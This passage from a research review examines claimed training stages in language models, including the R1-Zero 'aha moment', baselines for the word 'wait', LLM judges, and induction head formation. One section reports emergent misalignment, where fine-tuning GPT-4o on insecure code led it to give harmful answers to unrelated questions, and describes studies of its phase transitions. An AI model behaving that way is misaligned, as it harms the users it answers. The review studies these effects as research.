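Steady growth could also produce much the same curve. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains "wait" at the start, and that answers with the word earn slightly more reward, so that the odds of writing it grow by the same factor at every step. If that factor amounts to 2.72 per 1,000 steps, the share of answers with "wait" is:

| Step | Answers containing "wait" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
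| 4,000 | 0.5% |
| 7,000 | 10% |
| 8,000 | 23% |
| 10,400 | 77% |

This invented curve fits DeepSeek's description of the word as nearly absent, then occasional, then common, even though nothing changes at step 8,000. Isolated spikes would need another cause, such as a few answers that repeat the word many times.

### What the base model already did

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. They gave it 500 competition problems from MATH, with the same prompt that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, and counted reflections by cross-checking a keyword search against a language model's judgement. The base model already produced a fair number of reflections. In one answer it wrote "Aha!", and in another it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking" and tried again.

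The finished R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model on the same questions, but responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also found a reason answers might grow longer without better reasoning. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, compares the answers to a question with one another and makes the better ones more likely. It divides each answer's adjustment by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones, which could raise the raw count of every reflective word.

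### Other runs, measured from the start

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for an aha moment in a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, trained on logic puzzles. They plotted word frequencies over the first 1,800 steps. Words such as "check" and "verify" became more common slowly, with no sudden jumps, and the model already showed some reflection and verification by step 10. They concluded that a sudden aha moment is unlikely.

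Their run is only a partial test of DeepSeek's claim. It started from a model that developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so early reflection is less surprising than it would be in a base model. It also used different data and a different algorithm, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The gradual rise in the use of "check" and "verify" matches DeepSeek's first curve, so it does not contradict the second.

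Xie and colleagues also show how much the choice of words to search for can affect the result. Answers containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than answers without it, while those containing "reevaluate" scored lower. The unhyphenated spelling almost never appeared, so its result rests on very few answers. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched the output of a DeepSeek-R1 model for 17 reflective words and phrases, and "wait" accounted for 97.2% of the matches.

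*SRPO* (2025), from a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports a gradual rise in reflection during zero-RL on a base model with 32 billion weights. The team trained on mathematics for 840 steps and then added programming problems, having found that mathematics, unlike programming, encourages long answers. If a detector found a boundary near step 840 in this run, it might only be the change of data.

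D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) conducted the largest study of changes in reasoning strategy partway through an answer, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three models with GRPO and tested them every 50 steps, starting at step 0. A language model labelled more than a million answers for such changes, which appeared in about 6% of answers and did not become more frequent with training.

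Training improved these models only slightly, so the study is a weak test of whether R1-Zero learned to reflect during its much more successful training. The main model's accuracy rose from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crossword clues, and stayed near zero on sliding-block puzzles.

The study's headline comparison also makes shifts look more harmful than they are. The main model's answers were correct 2.6% of the time with a shift and 16.4% of the time without one. But about five-sixths of the answers with shifts came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

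| Task | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Crossword clues | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Sliding-block puzzles | about 0% | about 0% |

Hard questions probably also lead to more shifts. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same mathematics problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. When they did the same for the crossword clues, they found no significant difference.

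### Where "wait" comes from

The studies so far mostly test whether reflection increased. Kou and colleagues investigated where the word "wait" came from by measuring how often it appeared in responses to a standard set of mathematics problems, before and after each kind of training.

| Kind of training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
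| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Later training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Reasoning traces are written-out solutions, often copied from another reasoning model. The paper's text sets the cutoff for the fine-tuned models at 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens, ten times the cutoff for zero-RL. If anything, this stricter cutoff makes the contrast look smaller than it is.

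Across the 18 zero-RL runs, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In one run, Open-Reasoner-Zero with 32 billion weights improved from 10.8% to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective openings, such as "hmm" and "hold on", did not replace it.

The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, so the rate rose about 125-fold, to a final 0.29 uses per 1,000 tokens. General-Reasoner used the word mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, whose developers had included reasoning and synthetic data in pretraining, but they cannot confirm this. A larger Qwen3 base model trained with the same recipe stayed below the cutoff.

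In OLMo-3, a family of open models with public checkpoints, the word became common before any reinforcement learning. Its rate was at most 0.04 per 1,000 tokens throughout ordinary pretraining and 4.03 after mid-training, a later period of pretraining on selected data that included reasoning traces. The only mid-training measurement was at step 47,700, so the hundredfold rise could have been abrupt or spread over most of those steps. The timing suggests that the data caused the rise, but nobody tested this by removing the traces.

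When the base model already used "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it did so depended on the recipe. The rate rose under both released zero-RL recipes. In OLMo-3 it rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4, and in MiMo, another open model, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the rate fell to 0.81 times its initial value.

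They also took a base model that did not write "Wait" and fine-tuned it on 512 solutions with sentences that began with the word. The model then wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write the word once in three million tokens, although its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A version with a much higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure towards shorter answers does not explain why the word disappeared.

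### A judge that reversed the trend

Word counts don't directly measure reflection, so many researchers ask a language model to judge whether a sentence revises earlier work. Kou and colleagues tested two such judges on 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and a late zero-RL checkpoint, comparing their judgments with labels that human experts had agreed on. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revise earlier work.

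| Labels from | Base | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

According to the first judge, revisions became half as common during training, but according to the human labels they became about twelve times as common. The human-label estimate for the late checkpoint is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%, but even the lower end is above the estimate for the base model.

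The first judge looked about as reliable as the second by the usual measure, agreement with the experts corrected for chance (0.64 against 0.71). Its mistakes mattered so much because they were concentrated on the base model, where it marked revisions that the experts did not. Researchers therefore need to check a judge separately at each end of a run. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report good agreement between their judge and people (0.79), but an overall figure cannot show whether the judge made the same kinds of mistakes at every checkpoint.

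### From nothing, more often, or suddenly

The aha moment combines three claims: that reflection appeared from nothing, that it grew, and that it grew suddenly.

Reflection did not appear from nothing in R1-Zero, because its base model already reflected. Among other models, General-Reasoner comes closest to an example of the word "wait" appearing from nothing. One run in 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 27%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 18 runs came from only nine base models. Zero-RL may therefore occasionally produce the word from almost nothing, but it usually doesn't.

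The claim that reflection grew holds only for some recipes: R1-Zero, the logic-puzzle model, the Kuaishou model and both released recipes whose base model already used "wait". In OLMo-3, the word also became a better indicator of errors. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and let the model continue. The base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without one, while the final model did so after 73.7% and 25.4%. So training did more than add a verbal habit, which supports the view that reinforcement learning improves reflection.

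The claim of sudden growth is based on the second DeepSeek curve, and no other run has confirmed it. In OLMo-3, the rate of "wait" was already 1.24 times its starting value at step 200, then rose to 1.58 times at step 400 and about 3.5 times at step 1,900. The closest thing to a jump was in punctuation, where the share of uses written as "Wait" with a comma fell from 88.9% in the base model to 42.3% at step 1,900. Kou and colleagues describe this as a change of level after step 1,000, but they measured only one checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 1,900, in a single run.

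Defenders of an abrupt rise can reply that nobody has repeated the original experiment. R1-Zero is about 20 times the size of the largest model in the zero-RL comparison, and its spikes came after step 8,000, while the logic-puzzle curves stop at step 1,800. Kou and colleagues accept that training at the largest scale remains untested. They also cite a 2026 report by Tang and colleagues that self-verification and other behaviours emerged during zero-RL on a model with a trillion weights. However, Tang and colleagues do not say how often the base model used such markers.

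These are good reasons not to call the jump in R1-Zero false, but they do not make it an established stage, because it was seen in only one run, was measured in raw counts, and occurred near a change in the length limit. As Xie and colleagues note, DeepSeek released the model's weights but not its training code or data, so outsiders cannot simply repeat the training with new seeds.

### Emergent misalignment

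Researchers have also reported a sudden change during fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. This comparison leaves little doubt that the behaviour was new, but it cannot show how quickly the behaviour developed.

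Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in models with as few as 500 million weights. In some of them, fine-tuning changed only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition that can push the network's activity along just one direction, which made the internal change easy to follow. In every model they examined for this purpose, they report a rapid change in what the adapter had learned, which they call a "phase transition", and a corresponding change in behaviour.

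Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, dated the change from the model's outputs instead. They measured how much the whole distribution of its answers differed between points in fine-tuning, which does not require choosing a behaviour in advance. They then had a language model score the answers on qualities described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, to estimate how much of the total change each quality captured. They found that behaviour changed after the peak in the length of the gradient, an internal signal of the transition. The internal and behavioural changes are related, but whether they count as one boundary depends on how large a gap between them is allowed.

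Like the point of sharpest bend, a peak in the gradient's length or in the difference between answers gives a date for a transition without showing that one occurred. Turner and colleagues also counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. Suppose all answers stay coherent and the average alignment score falls steadily from 90 to 20, with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers below 30 would be only 2% when the average reached 50, but would climb to 84% as the average fell to 20. Plotting the average score beside the share would show whether the cutoff produced the jump.

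A transition found in several models is less likely to depend on one model or dataset, but testing several models does not measure the success rate across seeds.

### Measuring the behaviour before training

Many of these disputes could have been shorter if the first report had included a proper baseline. Kou and colleagues ask anyone who reports an aha moment to state whether and how often the base model already writes the marker. Researchers can apply the same rule to any behaviour that training supposedly creates by measuring it at step 0 in the same way as at every later checkpoint.

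- **Use a prompt that suits the base model.** With DeepSeek's prompt, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 0% of one set of mathematics problems in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but with no prompt beyond the question it solved 69%. A run that started from the first figure could show an enormous gain just by learning to cope with the prompt. If the later checkpoints need a particular prompt, report the base with that one and with its best one.
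- **Keep the sampling settings fixed.** At a temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks words) of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" about 2.5 times as often as its base. At 0.6 it wrote it 15 times as often, and 29% of its answers ran into the length limit.
- **Collect enough text to recognise a rare behaviour.** If a base model writes no "wait" in 10,000 tokens, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per 1,000, which is General-Reasoner's rate after training.
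- **Report rates as well as counts.** Give the number of uses per 1,000 tokens and the average length of an answer on separate curves, and mark every step at which someone changed the data, the length limit or another setting.
- **Go back beyond the start of reinforcement learning where checkpoints allow it.** For OLMo-3, step 0 of reinforcement learning shows that the base already wrote "wait", but only the earlier checkpoints show that the word arrived with mid-training.

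## A stage that held up: the formation of induction heads

Few declared stages have held up as well as the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Quill" has appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Ada" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed "Ada" last time and makes "Quill" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each token.

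*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) claimed that induction heads form abruptly early in training, and that a bump in the loss curve marks their formation. It also proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text when predicting later text.

### The evidence in 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap was below 0.15 nats (the usual unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, and about 0.4 nats from 5 billion onwards. Induction heads formed between those two points, and the loss briefly fell more steeply.

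The gap rises too fast to be following an ordinary exponential approach to its final value, plotted on a logarithmic axis. If it had approached 0.4 exponentially and passed 0.15 at 2.5 billion tokens, it would not have come within 5% of 0.4 until about 16 billion tokens.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models, which normally form none and show no jump, then showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

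The timing evidence had gaps. Each model had only one run, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The small models had a checkpoint every 50 million tokens, or about 40 in the window from 1 to 3 billion where their change occurred. The larger models had about 15 checkpoints at doubling intervals, so usually only one fell inside the window. The small models' learning rate was also warming up until 1.5 billion tokens. Warm-up alone cannot explain the jump, because one-layer models had the same warm-up without the jump, but it may have affected when the jump occurred.

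Two outside replications appeared with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found induction heads in two-layer models, and Tom Lieberum found likely examples in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Both supported the mechanism, but neither tested whether the heads form abruptly. Pythia training runs with different seeds later provided some evidence of this. Copying appeared abruptly within a run, though at widely varying steps across runs.

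### A formula for the date

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider tried to predict when the heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size (sequences per update) and the context size (tokens per sequence). They also included six public Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights.

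Their main measure was the prefix-matching score. They showed each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice. For every token in the second copy, they recorded how much of a head's attention went to the token that had followed it in the first copy. They averaged these values to score each head and used the highest head score as the model's score. They then fitted three joined straight lines (flat, rising, flat) to the curve of the model's score over training and took the first knot as the date of formation.

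To check that induction heads had formed, they compared the models' scores with those from simulated random attention. The three models with contexts of only 4, 8 and 16 tokens scored no higher than chance could produce, so they left those models out.

Each model had 30 checkpoints, spaced 1 million tokens apart up to 10 million, then 10 million apart up to 100 million, and 100 million apart after that. A boundary near 430 million tokens therefore falls between the checkpoints at 400 million and 500 million, a gap almost a quarter as long as all the training before the boundary.

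For batch size B and context size C, the number of updates before the heads form is about

$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 573{,}000$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed to form induction heads by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, because each update uses twice as many. Model size had no significant effect, but the confidence interval is wide enough that a model with 7 billion weights could form the heads up to 1.8 times earlier or later than one with 70 million.

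Aoyama and colleagues ran six configurations with three seeds each. The last column applies their formula with its unrounded coefficients.

| Batch size | Context size | Observed updates | Standard deviation between seeds | Updates by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 16,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 16% | 6,820 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 7% | 2,900 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 2% | 1,900 |
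| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 1,350 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 810 |

Within each configuration, results vary little between seeds. The formula gets the trend right but is off by a factor of up to 1.5. That is much more than the variation between seeds, so random variation between runs does not explain most of the error.

### What the correlation of 0.986 is worth

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. They calculated it on the same 35 models they had used to fit the formula, so it doesn't test how well the formula predicts the number for new models.

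Counting in tokens also inflates the agreement between prediction and observation. The number of tokens is the number of updates times B times C, so both the prediction and the observation contain B × C, which varied by a factor of about 4,000 and was known before training. For the six configurations in the table, predicting the same number of updates for every model would give token counts that correlate at 0.98 with the observed ones on a logarithmic scale. The formula's correlation is also 0.98, yet the constant prediction would miss all of the 25-fold variation in the actual number of updates.

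Their cross-validation is better evidence. They fitted the formula to 28 models, predicted the number of updates for the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been left out once. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the models left out. But these models were not very different from the ones used in the fit. All six Pythia models, for example, have the same batch and context sizes, so leaving one out usually left others like it in the fit.

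The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide a stricter test because they were not used to fit the formula. They had a context of 8,192 tokens and used about a million tokens per update, or roughly 128 sequences. The formula predicts that formation starts at about 375 updates, or 390 million tokens, but the change was observed between 1 and 3 billion tokens. Several things could explain the gap. The context is four times the longest one in the fit, and Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts delay the heads by making the right token harder to find. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which was still warming up, and the two studies defined the time of formation differently. Until someone tests the formula more widely, it is useful for summarizing one range of settings but can't be assumed to hold generally.

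### Why new conditions are a harder test

Changing the training conditions can show what determines when a stage boundary occurs, whereas new seeds cannot because they leave the training schedule unchanged. With a context length of 1,024 and a batch size of 16, the induction heads formed after 3,210 updates. The table shows what three explanations would predict from this result for a batch size of 128.

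| Explanation | Predicted updates |
|---|---|
| The number of updates sets the date | 3,210 |
| The formula's exponent is right | 1,490 |
| The number of tokens sets the date, as a schedule fixed in tokens would | 400 |

The observed figure was 970. The prediction from the formula's exponent is off by a factor of 1.5, the token explanation's by 2.4 and the update explanation's by 3.3. This comparison somewhat unfairly favours the formula, because the fit included a run with these settings. A proper test would require registering the exponent and a tolerance before training at batch sizes outside the original range.

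A theory of a stage should also predict when the stage will be absent. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed when 10% of positions held a repeated token and 90% of those repeats had the same successor as before. They did not form when the researchers swapped the two percentages, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs. A boundary created by the curve fitting alone would not depend on the data in this way.

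Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed when induction heads formed by altering real training data. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, they identified the examples that contributed most to induction heads, many of them repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML. Removing these examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

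These experiments are strong evidence that the stage has real causes. They are weaker evidence about whether it is sudden, because changes to the data or batch size would also speed up or slow down a gradual improvement.

### Why reported dates differ so much

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that induction heads formed at points ranging from 64 million to 2 billion tokens into training, while Olsson and colleagues reported 1 to 3 billion for their small models. Much of this range comes from the training settings. In the six configurations above, the heads formed at points ranging from 21 million to 430 million tokens.

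Definitions add to the spread. Aoyama and Wilcox used the first checkpoint above a threshold, the later formula uses the first knot, and Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the slope of the in-context learning score. The metric matters as well. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each of four metrics, which give these dates for a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024:

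| Metric | Updates |
|---|---|
| Attention to the right token (prefix matching) | 2,900 |
| How much one head raises the right token's score | 3,170 |
| Average rank of the right token among the model's predictions | 3,410 |
| Accuracy | 9,200 |

Accuracy changes last because it credits a prediction only when the right token ranks first, so raising that token from 50,257th place to second doesn't improve accuracy. At a batch size of 512, the model seemed from its accuracy to have failed to learn the task, although the average rank improved abruptly. Anyone who required two metrics to agree within a factor of two would accept the first three dates as one boundary and treat the accuracy date as a separate one.

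Sparse checkpoints can make induction heads seem to form later than they did. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dates them to 20 billion tokens into training in OLMoE, but that is the model's earliest public checkpoint, so the heads could have formed at any time before it.

### In-context learning does not depend mostly on these heads

Later evidence has weakened the larger claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They disabled each kind of head in 12 models and measured how well the models still learned a task from ten examples.

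Disabling function-vector heads did much more damage than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as much damage as disabling random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads stayed active. Earlier experiments had not separated the two kinds, and some heads perform both functions.

The result depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss gap between early and late tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had described their evidence for large models as correlational. Their claim remains well supported for small attention-only models and their own measure, but not for learning from examples in large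 models.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads in the Pythia models started as induction heads, while no function-vector heads became induction heads. Induction heads appeared sharply around step 1,000, and function-vector heads strengthened gradually from about step 16,000. Induction may therefore help models develop the function-vector mechanism, but Yin and Steinhardt did not test this by removing induction heads during training.

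### A sharp rise with gradual preparation

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the arrival of induction heads as abrupt. Induction scores and copying do rise abruptly, but other measurements change well before the jump. In Howe's networks, attention to the previous token developed before copying. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, attention to the previous token grew throughout stages LM3 and LM4.

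Small models trained on artificial tasks show what can happen before induction heads form. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues found that models first predicted from how often single tokens had occurred in the context, then switched rapidly to using pairs of tokens. The simpler method appeared to delay the better one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that first-layer heads helped lower the loss early on, but that their direct contribution hardly mattered once induction heads had formed. But preparation by other parts is not always necessary. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up an induction head. Those three developed slightly faster without the other 16.

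Chen, Luo and Pan found no special batch of data that triggers the change. The influential examples were spread evenly over the period they studied, and induction scores still rose when they ignored 95% of the examples. They conclude that the heads develop steadily as training data accumulates, even though the score rises sharply. Steady development could produce a sharp rise if the parts of the mechanism are useful only in combination, as the critic of Timaeus suggested for S-shaped loss curves.

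Which heads perform induction varies more than the stage does. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), training from scratch with three seeds produced induction heads at 12 different positions, with no overlap between any two seeds. Xu compared the heads that first performed induction in three models of about a billion active weights with those that performed it at the end of training. Of the heads in either set, only about a third were in both, because some early heads stopped performing induction and others started later. The claim that induction heads form early therefore holds across seeds and models, but an early list of those heads may not stay accurate even for the rest of the same run.
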